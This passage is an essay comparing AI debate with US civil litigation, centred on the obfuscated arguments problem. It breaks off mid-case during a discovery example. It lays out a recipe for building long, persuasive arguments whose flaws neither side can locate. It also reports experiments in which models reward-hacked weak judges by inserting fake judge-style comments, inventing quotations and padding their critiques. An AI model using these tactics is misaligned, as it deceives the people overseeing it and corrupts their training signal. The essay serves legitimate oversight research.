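# Is complexity in litigation an instance of the obfuscated arguments problem?

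## AI debate, litigation and why they are compared

AI debate is a method for training and overseeing AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them, usually a person, picks the winner. Similarly, in a lawsuit, two sides argue about what happened, and a jury that was not there chooses between them. In both settings, the two sides can produce far more material than the judge or jury can check. Researchers who work on AI debate call one stubborn form of this difficulty the obfuscated arguments problem. Courts have dealt with overlong and overcomplicated cases for centuries, so they are an obvious place to look for evidence about the problem and for remedies, but their experience only helps if they face the same problem.

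### Judging answers that a person cannot check

Developers train AI systems in large part by rewarding good answers, so somebody has to be able to tell which answers are good. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by how hard it is for people to judge the results. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, and can recognise success in others that they cannot perform, such as a robot's backflip. In harder tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for a person to notice, even with an explanation. They proposed using a second AI system, as capable as the first, to find these flaws and point them out.

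In AI debate, two AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a person decides which of them said the most useful true things. One side's gain is the other's loss. The system defending the true answer is called the honest debater, and its opponent is called the dishonest debater.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate might go when one system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer defends the function by tracing through it. The reviewer objects to one step of the trace, saying that a library it calls does not behave that way. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the live system runs a different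 version. The human judge can then settle the dispute by checking the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

Irving and colleagues use an example about prime numbers to explain why one thread of argument can settle a question that has thousands. Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, too many for anyone to check by counting. The rules make her also give a figure for the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, and Bob, her opponent, says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob chooses again, and they continue until a single number remains. The judge only has to do some arithmetic and test that number for primality.

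Bob wins against a false figure only because he can tell which half is wrong at every split, which in effect means he can count the primes himself. The 2018 theory allows for this by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power. The honest answer then wins for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. If the same judge assessed single answers directly, the method would work only for problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check once somebody produces them.

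Irving and colleagues based the whole proposal on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting. In their own small experiment, two agents argued about a handwritten digit by revealing a few of its pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

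### The obfuscated arguments problem

Real debaters, human or machine, have limits, and *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a problem that can result. In its experiments, people who knew physics debated physics problems before judges who did not. Barnes and Christiano found several tricks that helped the dishonest debater and changed the rules to stop them. They then found one they could not fix, the obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false conclusion whose few flawed steps neither debater can locate.

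Suppose a promoter shows an investor a plan for a new restaurant. The plan predicts a profit in the first year, based on three hundred estimates of things like rent, spoilage, staff turnover and the number of diners. The investor consults a woman who has run restaurants on that street for twenty years. She knows the restaurant will lose money, and the promoter privately knows it too. Two or three of the estimates must be badly wrong, but neither of them could say which. Each one she checks seems reasonable, so she can only tell the investor that there is a mistake somewhere. The promoter replies that if there were a mistake, someone with her experience could point to it. An investor who has never run a restaurant would hear the same exchange if the plan were sound and the critic were bluffing.

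How often this would happen in practice is less certain than the logic. Elizabeth Barnes said on the AI safety podcast AXRP that her team had not robustly shown it by experiment, though she was still pessimistic. They had built and examined a number of such arguments and concluded that a practised debater could probably produce them in general. Geoffrey Irving, who had hired her at OpenAI, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that researchers still have no good solution. He also thinks there is a fair chance that every other scheme for using AI to help supervise very capable AI will run into the same problem.

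### How a US civil case runs

A civil case is a dispute between private parties, or between a private party and the government, over money or some other remedy. It does not result in a prison sentence. For example, a homeowner might sue because she believes a chemical plant has contaminated her well.

She begins by filing a complaint that sets out what she believes happened, which legal rights the company violated and what she wants from the court. The company responds to each allegation, or asks the judge to dismiss the case because the law offers no remedy even if everything in the complaint is true.

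If the case survives, it moves to discovery, where each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. In a large case, the documents can run to millions of pages. The homeowner's lawyers might get the plant's maintenance logs, internal emails and groundwater tests.

Documents alone will not show whether a solvent travelled two miles through gravel, so each side hires specialists. The homeowner's hydrologist writes an expert report giving her opinion and the data and method behind it, and the company's hydrologist disagrees in a separate report. Each side's lawyers can usually question the other's expert under oath before trial. The judge may bar an expert whose method is unreliable, and may end the case at this point if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts. Most suits never reach trial, often because the parties settle.

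At trial the lawyers present witnesses and documents and cross-examine the other side's witnesses. The judge then instructs the jury on the law, and the jury returns a verdict. The homeowner normally carries the burden of proof, so she loses if she doesn't persuade the jury. The loser can appeal, but appeal courts mostly look for legal mistakes and seldom reconsider the facts.

In a trial, the judge decides questions of law, including what evidence the jury may hear. The fact-finder, which is either the jury or a judge sitting without one, decides what happened. The "judge" in AI debate therefore corresponds to the fact-finder in litigation. In a dispute over groundwater, for example, jurors who may know nothing about the subject must choose between two hydrologists.

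### Evidence law as a model for debate

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, compared AI debate with litigation in a short post, *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*. He argued that few other human debates have stakes as high as litigation, and that those that do, such as parliamentary and electoral debates, restrict speakers less and aim less at the truth. In court, as in AI debate, a human makes the final decision on the facts. Evidence law, the rules about what a fact-finder may hear, is based on the assumption that the fact-finder makes mistakes.

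Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case at all more or less probable, and relevant evidence is generally admissible. Most of the law consists of exceptions. Some are specific, such as the limits on using a person's character to prove that he acted in keeping with it, or on repeating what somebody said outside court. Rule 403 gives judges more discretion, letting them exclude relevant evidence when dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweigh its value as proof. O'Keefe suggested two uses for these rules in AI debate. Designers could treat the exceptions as a catalogue of arguments that mislead human judges. They could also build the rules into the debate, by training debaters not to make such arguments or by having a mediator remove them before the judge sees them.

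Work on AI debate gives some support to the worry about fallible judges. At the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI safety research body, reported that debate can backfire when the debaters exploit systematic biases in the judge. But a mediator who screens out inflammatory or misleading material would have little to remove from an obfuscated argument, because nearly all of its steps are sound. The mediator could bar it for being long and confusing, but Barnes and Christiano point out that honest arguments can be long and intricate too, and they found no feature that reliably separates honest arguments from obfuscated ones. O'Keefe's post does not discuss obfuscated arguments, so extending his parallel to them requires an argument he did not make.

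The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found the parallel sensible but warned that evidence law may not generalise to what AI debate needs, because he thought it was specialised for deciding guilt or innocence. The Federal Rules of Evidence in fact govern civil trials as well as criminal ones. His concern still applies, though, because the rules developed around human witnesses and lay jurors. A rule limiting evidence of a witness's old convictions, for example, has no obvious use when both debaters are language models.

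A commenter on the post questioned whether the rules had evolved towards truth. The commenter suggested that they might have evolved to serve the legal system's other purposes, and that the people who changed them might have been wrong about which kinds of evidence mislead. O'Keefe answered that truth is the rules' stated goal and that their content is mostly consistent with it, since evidence needs only slight relevance to be admitted and most of the exceptions make sense as corrections for the ways people misweigh evidence. He wrote that the system pursues its other aims mainly by other means, such as time limits on bringing a suit. He granted that a few rules, such as attorney-client privilege, keep out the truth on purpose.

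That is a fair defence of the rules' purpose, but it is less relevant to the commenter's second point, about whether the rules work. Courts rarely learn from an independent source whether a verdict was right, so they have had little feedback to improve on. Researchers can at least stage debates about questions whose answers they already know.

Barnes makes a broader claim about human debate. When Filan asked whether clever systems would simply learn to persuade, she said she too had once found AI debate unpromising, given how dismal political debate is. She had come to discount that evidence because "people just really haven't tried that hard" to design debate formats for truthfulness. She meant this as a reason not to dismiss AI debate, and she was not talking about courts in particular. If it applies even partly to courts, it weakens the comparison in both directions. A failure in court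 would be little evidence of what a better format could do, and the long use of a court practice would not guarantee that anyone had adjusted it for accuracy.

She also named things that no court can do. A researcher can save a copy of a debater from early in the debate and question it later. The copy does not know how the argument has gone since, so the researcher can catch the debater changing its story. The two debaters would probably be copies of one model, which would make them more evenly matched than a homeowner and a chemical company. A trial exists to decide the case at hand, whereas the verdict in an AI debate is mainly a training signal. Over many debates, the rewards are supposed to produce a system that gives true answers. According to Barnes, a single transcript is good evidence only if the losing side played well.

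### What hangs on the answer

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, shows where the problem matters in practice. A safety case, an idea borrowed from other industries, is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The setting here is an AI company that uses an AI agent to do research. The agent works in a sealed data centre for, say, twelve hours and sends back something like a research paper. It might sabotage the research, for instance by faking results, in ways the staff cannot detect.

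To argue that it will not, the company would train the agent through debate and then defend four claims: that the agent has learned to play the debate game well, that playing well means giving correct answers nearly all the time, that the agent stays that accurate in use because training continues, and that the remaining errors are too few to do unacceptable harm.

Obfuscated arguments threaten the claim that good play in a debate leads to correct answers. Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI support that claim by comparing debate with a procedure too large to carry out, which would spell out every argument and counterargument and put each line of dispute before a simulated human judge. A debate is meant to reach the same result by following only one line. The full procedure would expose an obfuscated argument, but a debate between systems of limited power might not, and the dishonest debater would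 then be rewarded. A forum version of the sketch lists what debate still needs before it can supply a reliable training signal: a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and some assurance that the system is not holding back strategies during training. The team did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument along these lines.

Their hopes rested on a debate format that was then unpublished. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since published it, with a proof that it mitigates the problem for stable arguments, in which small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims (the smaller claims that make up a debater's argument) change the conclusion only slightly. True arguments that are not stable lose. The definition of stability in an early preprint caused an error in the main theorem, which three of the authors found and fixed. Irving, who is also an author of that paper,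 said in 2026 that the field has no good solution, which suggests that he does not consider the problem solved.

So it would be useful to know that some human institution already copes with obfuscated arguments, and harmful to believe this if it is false. If the chemical company has buried a damning groundwater test among two million pages, somebody at the company may well know that it exists, and a court can order people to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Questioning a debater who has made an obfuscated argument would not reveal the flaw, because the debater does not know where it is either. The two hydrologists' reports may be closer to an obfuscated argument, if one contains a mistake that neither hydrologist can find. Does the obfuscated arguments problem arise in litigation and get managed there, or does litigation involve a different problem?

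## How an obfuscated argument is built and why its flaw stays hidden

Whether lawsuits contain obfuscated arguments depends on what makes the flaw in such an argument hard to find. The idea came from work at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020, when a small team had people debate physics puzzles and watched how the dishonest side won.

### Physics debates in front of lay judges

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe the first half-year of this work. They took their puzzles from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky questions that need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the trapped air weighs almost nothing.)

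The debaters, who understood the physics well, stood in for AI systems that know more than the people supervising them. Barnes and Christiano tried paid online workers as judges, but many were inattentive. To find judges who read carefully and did not already know the answer, they then accepted only people who answered all five questions of a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

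The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. In theory the honest debater has a built-in advantage, and judges doing slightly better than guessing would not have demonstrated that advantage.

Free-form debates fell well short of this, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and kept returning to the most appealing part of the argument. So the team imposed a structure in which, each round, both debaters backed their position with two to four short claims and objected to the other side's claims. One disputed objection then became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided only the last and narrowest dispute.

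"The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with its trapped air, and the dishonest debater switched between the two meanings depending on which claim was under attack. The team responded by questioning a saved copy of the debater.

They had no answer to the next problem, which Barnes ran into while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from each of two pipes. She was confident that, ignoring friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe and would push its water farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but even though she had written it herself, she could not point to the faulty step when she played the honest side.

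A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing and given the right verdict anyway. Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on that, because the judge would be weighing two large arguments as wholes, and they expected this to work less well the further a subject was from what the judge understood. They had designed the debates so that a verdict would depend on one very small claim.

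Barnes and Christiano later found that they could build arguments of this kind for every physics question they were studying. They drew each argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and each claim branching into the claims that support it. At the early branches they could not tell which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without reading every claim. When a reader asked whether they had shown the trees to other experts, Barnes replied that they had not done so systematically. The judgement that an expert could not find the flaws therefore comes mostly from the people who built the arguments.

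### Building an argument around an unknown error

Barnes and Christiano also gave a general recipe, which the restaurant promoter could follow. He has to defend the claim that the restaurant will make a profit in its first year, which he knows is false. He looks for a related claim that is probably true if the restaurant will succeed and about 50% likely to be true if it will fail, perhaps "At least ninety people will eat there on a typical Friday." The claim has to sound like something an honest promoter would say, and it has to be substantial enough to help him if it is false and the investor accepts it. He then asserts that ninety people will come, and that if they do, the restaurant will make a profit. When somebody challenges either statement, he treats it as the new claim to defend and repeats the procedure.

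The even odds hide the flaw. The woman advising the investor would know to attack the claim of ninety people on a Friday if failing restaurants almost never drew that many, and to attack the step from full tables to profit if they almost always did. At fifty-fifty she has to guess, and so would the promoter if anyone asked him. After many repetitions, either he happens to be defending something true, or the investor has let him assume many false claims, and with enough of them he can easily support a false conclusion.

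People can produce something similar without deliberately following the recipe. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who submits a change that puts all the logic for some task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that the function is full of bugs without knowing where they are, and the programmer probably does not know either.

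An example from formal logic shows how a debater can be certain that an argument has a flaw without being able to tell where it is. In logic, "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Let F be the false claim that the dishonest debater has to defend. Let A be a claim that neither debater can settle and that both consider as likely to be true as false, such as the claim that a certain digit of pi, far beyond any that a computer has reached, is even. The dishonest debater asserts A, and also asserts that A implies F. Since F is false, exactly one of these two statements is false. If A is true, the implication is false, and if A is false, the implication is true and A is the false statement. To tell which one is false, a debater would have to know whether the digit is even.

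The honest debater can ask for support for each statement. The dishonest debater then brings in two more claims with even odds, B and C, and builds support out of them in the same way:

- A is true because B implies A, and because (B implies A) implies A.
- A implies F because C implies (A implies F), and because (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F).

The argument now ends in four statements, or leaves, and which of them is false depends on A, B and C.

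| A | B or C | The one false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| true | C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| true | C is false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |
| false | B is true | B implies A |
| false | B is false | (B implies A) implies A |

In the top row, A is true and F is false, so "A implies F" is false. C is true, so "C implies (A implies F)" has a true premise and a false conclusion, which makes it false. The statement paired with it has that false leaf as its premise, so it counts as true. Both leaves that support A have A as their conclusion, so they are also true. The other rows work the same way, and each row has a one-in-four chance.

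The debaters can keep splitting. Each round doubles the number of leaves, and exactly one is still false, so after ten rounds one of 1,024 leaves is false. The dishonest debater never needs to know which one. Each split takes only one new claim with even odds, and since a debate follows only one line of the argument, ten such claims are enough. To choose correctly at every split, the honest debater would have to settle a series of questions that neither side can answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the problem this way, as a dishonest strategy that takes little effort but forces the honest debater to solve an intractable problem.

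The logic shows only that the structure works, and no judge would accept a physics argument made of digits of pi. The recipe's relevant, honest-sounding claims are meant to persuade the judge, and producing them depends on the debater's skill.

### Why the judge cannot tell the difference

If obfuscated arguments looked odd in some consistent way, a judge could learn to reject them. Barnes and Christiano illustrate the judge's difficulty with an example from cryptography, though they do not think this particular example would cause trouble in a real debate. RSA-2048 is the product of two very large primes that are extremely hard to find. The question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself.

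The honest debater says that it has, because a mathematical test shows that the number is not prime. To prove that the test works, she argues that a certain lemma is true and that it implies the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite. The dishonest debater picks a value X and argues that the number has no prime factor below X and none above X, and therefore none at all. He chooses X so that both debaters consider a factor below it about as likely as a factor above it.

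The honest debater knows that at least one of the dishonest debater's two statements is wrong, because her own proof is correct, but she does not know which. If she could always tell, she could factor RSA-2048 with about a thousand correct answers by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible factors. The dishonest debater can give the same reply word for word, saying that her proof must contain a mistake because his own argument is correct, but that he does not know which step is wrong.

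Barnes and Christiano say this example is too easy because the two arguments are visibly different in kind. The honest debater might persuade the judge that checking her proof is far easier than factoring the number. If so, her opponent's failure to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that there is none, while her own failure to name a factor isn't evidence of anything. The proof is also not very long, as Barnes told Filan. A judge could also learn to distrust any argument that depends on a famously hard computation.

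The physics arguments had no such giveaway. Barnes and Christiano considered two features that might have distinguished the dishonest ones. One was that a dishonest argument does not reflect the debater's real reasons for a belief. But an honest expert often cannot give her real reasons either. She may know the answer through concepts and instincts from years of practice, and for a lay judge she has to build a longer argument without them. Those concepts are of little help in finding a mistake in someone else's long argument, just as Barnes's confidence about perpetual motion was of little help with the Bernoulli argument.

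The other feature of dishonest arguments was that they were long and needed every step to hold, but honest arguments were often much the same. Two honest trees already had about thirty claims each when the team had expanded less than half of each tree. At the ends of the branches, the debaters disagreed at most over whether a claim was almost certain or only 96% likely. If an argument needs thirty steps and each is independently 96% likely to be true, the chance that all thirty are true is only 29%. At 99% per step, it is 74%. To side with the honest debater, a judge who knows little physics would often have to be at least 99% sure of a claim about physics, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

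So the judge hears much the same exchange whether the argument is honest or dishonest. The steps the judge checks are all correct in an honest argument and almost all correct in a dishonest one.

The honest debater can also say that if her argument contained a mistake, her opponent would have found it by now. Barnes and Christiano make the failure of this response part of their definition of the problem. It works only if she can convince the judge, and the claim may be untrue, or the debater may not know whether it is true, or she may know it from experience she cannot pass on. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics, she might be suspicious of an opponent who reasoned through all the forces, because arguments from energy are generally simpler. In a debate about quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like, and most judges are in that position about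 most subjects. An expert's suspicion of an argument does not help much unless she can explain it to somebody who has never solved such a problem.

A debate format would help a great deal if it could separate arguments in which the debaters would quickly see which branch held any flaw from arguments in which they would not. In a discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes counted such a format among the remaining hopes.

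### How much checking it takes

When the honest debater does not know where the flaw is, she can do no better than pick steps at random, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also notes. Her chance of finding the flaw is then simple to calculate.

If one leaf among 1,024 is false, checking 50 at random finds it about 5% of the time. A 50% chance of finding it takes 512 checks, and a 95% chance takes 973, which is nearly the whole argument. If the debaters split ten more times, there are about a million leaves, and 50 checks find the false one about once in 21,000 attempts. An ordinary debate does worse on an argument of either size, because it follows a single line down to one leaf.

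Random checks work much better when flaws are common. If 20% of the leaves are false, each check has an 80% chance of landing on a true one. The chance that twenty checks all land on true leaves is 0.8^20, or a little over 1%, so twenty checks find a false leaf about 99% of the time, almost regardless of the argument's size.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can safely trust an argument that is small enough to check thoroughly. A judge can also trust a robust argument, meaning one whose conclusion fails only if many of its steps are false, because a few random checks would expose a false step. They believe many important decisions depend on arguments of neither kind. A judge who could check every step would not need a debate, since both sides could write out their whole arguments.

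A dishonest debater can also take an error that would be obvious in one place and spread it over the whole argument. Barnes and colleagues work through a counting debate like the one about primes, but with debaters who can count exactly only over short stretches and have to estimate over long ones. Suppose the dishonest debater overstates the total by eight. He adds about four to his estimate for each half, which is too little to stand out from normal estimating error. The honest debater has to guess which half to challenge, and whichever she picks, the debate drops the other half along with about half of the excess. After three splits, an excess of about one remains. If it takes twenty splits to reach a stretch short enough to count, the figure for that stretch will probably be correct, and the dishonest debater will appear to have told the truth.

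Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw under the older rules. Barnes told Filan that she worried about draws as much as losses, because debates that constantly end in a draw are useless for training.

### A test for lawsuits

These results suggest two questions about any false conclusion that survives in a lawsuit. Does any party know where the flaw is? And could the parties find it with the time, money and expertise they have before the decision?

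| | Search would find the flaw in time | Search would not find the flaw in time |
|---|---|---|
| **A party knows where it is** | An ordinary mistake or lie | A hidden fact, which that party could reveal |
| **No party knows where it is** | A mistake that more checking would catch | An obfuscated argument, if a few flaws decide the outcome |

The "if" in the last cell is a third condition. An expert report may contain dozens of unnoticed small errors that don't affect its conclusion. If the conclusion is wrong only because a large share of the steps are wrong, checking twenty steps at random will probably reveal the problem. The difficult case is a long argument whose conclusion depends on two or three steps.

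In a lawsuit, we have to ask separately what each party knows about the flaw. Theoretical work on AI debate mostly treats the two sides as equals. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens when one debater knows where the flaw is and the other does not. Irving answered that the debaters in their setting are the same model or similar ones, with access to the same rules of thumb. If the honest debater can also see the other's reasoning, or at least the material it is working from, he thinks the dishonest one should not be able to hide anything. He added that this would not hold if one debater were much stronger than the other or very different from it. In a lawsuit between a chemical company and a homeowner, the parties are very different, and the homeowner cannot read the notes of the company's lawyers.

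Barnes and Christiano's definition also assumes that both debaters know the conclusion is false. This matters because AI debate is meant to get a system to reveal what it knows. If neither debater knew whether the restaurant would fail, the investor would be badly informed, but the debate format would not be at fault. If the adviser knows that it will fail and still cannot convince the investor, the format has failed to get that knowledge to the investor.

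### What later experiments have tested

There is still little evidence that obfuscation happens in practice. Irving wrote in the 2025 discussion that follow-up experiments on debate and related methods had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", and that researchers had done too little detailed work on it as a result. UK AISI hoped to run more debates with human participants and to build sets of questions designed to bring out obfuscated arguments.

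Barnes replied that she wanted well-trained, well-informed judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a standard that requires them to reach the right answer very reliably. She pointed out that researchers who only try to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin need many debates, so each debate has to be shallow and use few resources. A shallow debate is unlikely to expose a flaw hidden by the length of the argument.

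Experiments in 2026 finally trained capable models through debate, but their aim was to study reward hacking, in which a model exploits its judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. This tends to happen when a weaker AI model acts as the judge and its verdicts serve as the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one model to solve competition mathematics problems for such a judge. In a second version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong.

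Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's or the critic's words, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. With a critic, accuracy rose to 74.7% and stayed there, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic.

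That is good news for debate as a training method, but it is only weak evidence about obfuscated arguments. Kenton and colleagues measured whether the solver's final answers were right and how accurately the judge assessed them, but not whether a critic that knew an answer was wrong could find the faulty step. Their debates had a solution, a critique of at most 150 words and sometimes a rebuttal, without the repeated splitting of claims into subclaims that the recipe requires. The judge also had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was. Kenton and colleagues point out that a judge who has spotted a flaw may then still need to solve the problem, which removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

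One of their side experiments comes closer. They trained the critic on a fixed set of solutions and gave it the correct verdicts. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict. A critic that can tell an answer is wrong but cannot convince the judge is in much the same position as the honest debater in Barnes's physics debates. However, Kenton and colleagues suspect that the slow improvement came from noisy feedback or a judge that was hard to persuade, and the experiment cannot show whether the critic could identify the faulty step.

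The critics learned cruder tactics than obfuscation. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem, because length impressed the judge. When the team weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare the ideal critic to "a highly motivated defense attorney" who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. They admit that the real critic fell short, with its bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge recognise a catastrophic flaw. A debater that can win with such tactics has no reason to learn how to build a thousand-leaf argument, so obfuscation may show up only once judges are good enough to resist them. The word limit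 may also matter, since Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that it stops the critic from explaining subtle flaws.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate without any training in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. With the strongest models, adding a critic raised judges' accuracy on logic puzzles by about 11 percentage points over a single adviser explaining its own answer, mostly because the judges rejected more wrong answers. Further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing. The critic was free to agree with the solution, so no debater had to defend an answer known to be false. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly accepted the critic's opinion without checking it, since they did much worse when the critic was wrong. An obfuscated argument would be a hard test for such judges, because the critic could only tell them that there was a mistake somewhere. Guan and Hou (2026) did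 start from the obfuscation problem in *When Debate Fails*, but they kept their debates shallow and did not measure obfuscation.

The problem may also be rarer than Barnes and Christiano feared. By 2025 Barnes found it "definitely plausible" that the recipe does not work for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. She also thought that the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on several independent lines of evidence instead of one long chain.

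## Facts that one party knows and hides in volume

Suppose the chemical company has a groundwater test showing that its solvent was moving towards the homeowner's well. Destroying the test would be dangerous, because courts punish that severely when they learn of it. The company has safer ways to hide it. It can hand the test over among a million other pages or in files so disordered that she cannot tell what she has, or it can answer a slightly narrower question than she asked and leave the test out. In each case, somebody at the company knows what the test showed or can look it up.

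### Too many pages and too little order

In *Raymond James & Associates, Inc. v. 50 North Front St. TN, LLC* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee ordered 50 North to search its emails for certain terms, review the results and produce those that Raymond James had requested. 50 North ran the search, removed the legally privileged emails and handed over everything else, about 800,000 pages. By Raymond James's count, which 50 North did not dispute, 49 of the first hundred documents were completely irrelevant, including emails about renovating a tattoo parlour in Ohio. Raymond James hired contract lawyers to review the production document by document, and the judge ordered 50 North to pay at least part of the bill.

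According to a summary of *Gottlieb v. Iskowitz* (2012) by the law firm K&L Gates, a California plaintiff repeatedly disobeyed orders to produce documents, then delivered 15 million pages with no index or page numbers. A review of a tenth of the documents suggested that most were irrelevant. The appeal court upheld terminating sanctions, which end the case against the party who broke the rules. A ten per cent sample is more than enough to show that most of the documents are irrelevant, but it has only a one-in-ten chance of including a single damaging letter.

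In US federal civil cases, Rule 34(b)(2)(E) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party produce documents either as it keeps them in the usual course of business or organised and labelled to match the categories in the request. If the request names no format for electronic files, the party must use the format it ordinarily keeps them in or one that the other side can reasonably use. The parties can agree on different arrangements, or the judge can order them.

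In *Money Mailer LLC v. Wade Brewer* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington read the rule as forbidding a party to dump a mass of poorly organised documents on its opponent, who must be able to identify the relevant ones easily. In a Nevada case that the law firm Sidley summarised, a plaintiff offered the defendants access to thirty boxes of paper, and the judge ordered him to label the documents well enough to show which request each one answered.

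The duty has limits. In a case reported in eDiscovery Today's *No further organizing needed for production court rules* (2024), the defendants had produced emails in a usable format with their metadata. Judge Dudek, a federal judge, held that they did not also have to say which request each email answered.

A party can produce a huge volume of documents without trying to hide anything. In a suit over care in Minnesota's state facilities, the defendants produced almost 2.6 million pages a few weeks before witnesses were due to testify under oath. The court refused to punish them because the plaintiffs had fought to keep their requests broad, as K&L Gates explains in its note on *Murphy v. Piper*. In its order in *Murphy et al v. Minnesota Department of Human Services et al*, the court also found no evidence that the defendants meant to mix irrelevant documents with relevant ones.

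50 North argued that Rule 34 did not require it to check whether its emails were relevant, because it had produced them as it kept them in the usual course of business. The judge doubted that the rule allows this when there are so many electronic files, but he did not have to decide, because his own order had told 50 North to review the emails. The argument still shows a weakness in the rule's first option, because the order in which a company usually keeps its records can be useless to anybody suing it.

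### Complaints indexed by name

Sears, the department-store chain, kept its records that way. In November 1970 a pair of pyjamas caught fire in Royal Oak, Michigan, and severely burned the boy wearing them. He sued Sears, which he believed had made and sold the pyjamas. In July 1975 his lawyers asked for the company's records of all complaints about injuries or deaths from children's nightwear catching fire. Such records could show that the pyjamas were dangerous and that Sears knew it or should have known.

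In *Kozlowski v. Sears, Roebuck & Co* (1976), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, Sears replied that it indexed claims alphabetically by the claimant's name, not by type of product. Finding the pyjama complaints would mean going through every claim in the index, which Sears called the equivalent of an impossible task. It offered to pay for the child's lawyer to travel to Chicago, where it kept the files, and look for himself or confirm that the search could not be done.

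Judge Julian borrowed a phrase from earlier cases and called this offer a gigantic "do it yourself" kit. He held that a company may not excuse itself from discovery by keeping records in a way that conceals the relevant ones or makes them unduly hard to find. Otherwise any business with enough paper could defeat discovery by filing it badly and then claiming that searching it is too burdensome. He also refused to make the child, who was poor, bear the consequences of an indexing scheme the child did not control.

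Sears had still not produced the complaints when Julian ruled, though a magistrate had ordered it to in January 1976. In July, Julian found that Sears had disobeyed deliberately and entered judgment against it on liability, but offered to withdraw the judgment if it complied fully by mid-September. Sears produced some other documents and asked him to lift the judgment, and he refused. So the child won on liability without anybody learning how many complaints about burning nightwear, if any, were in the index.

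### Letters in another drug's files

In January 1986 a two-year-old girl in Washington State, Jennifer Pollock, had seizures that left her with severe, permanent brain damage. Too much theophylline, the main ingredient of an asthma medicine called Somophyllin Oral Liquid, had caused the seizures. Her family sued the paediatrician who had prescribed it, James Klicpera, and the manufacturer, Fisons. Klicpera made claims against Fisons for failing to warn him.

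*Washington State Physicians Insurance Exchange & Ass'n v. Fisons Corp* (1993), a Washington Supreme Court opinion, quotes the exchanges that followed. In November 1986 Klicpera's lawyers asked for any letters the company had sent to physicians about theophylline toxicity in children. Fisons answered that it would produce any such letters "regarding Somophyllin Oral Liquid." The company's own brochures used the two names interchangeably, and the change looks like a harmless clarification. In June 1981 Fisons had written to a small number of influential physicians about life-threatening theophylline toxicity in children with viral infections. That letter matched the request exactly, but Fisons did not produce it.

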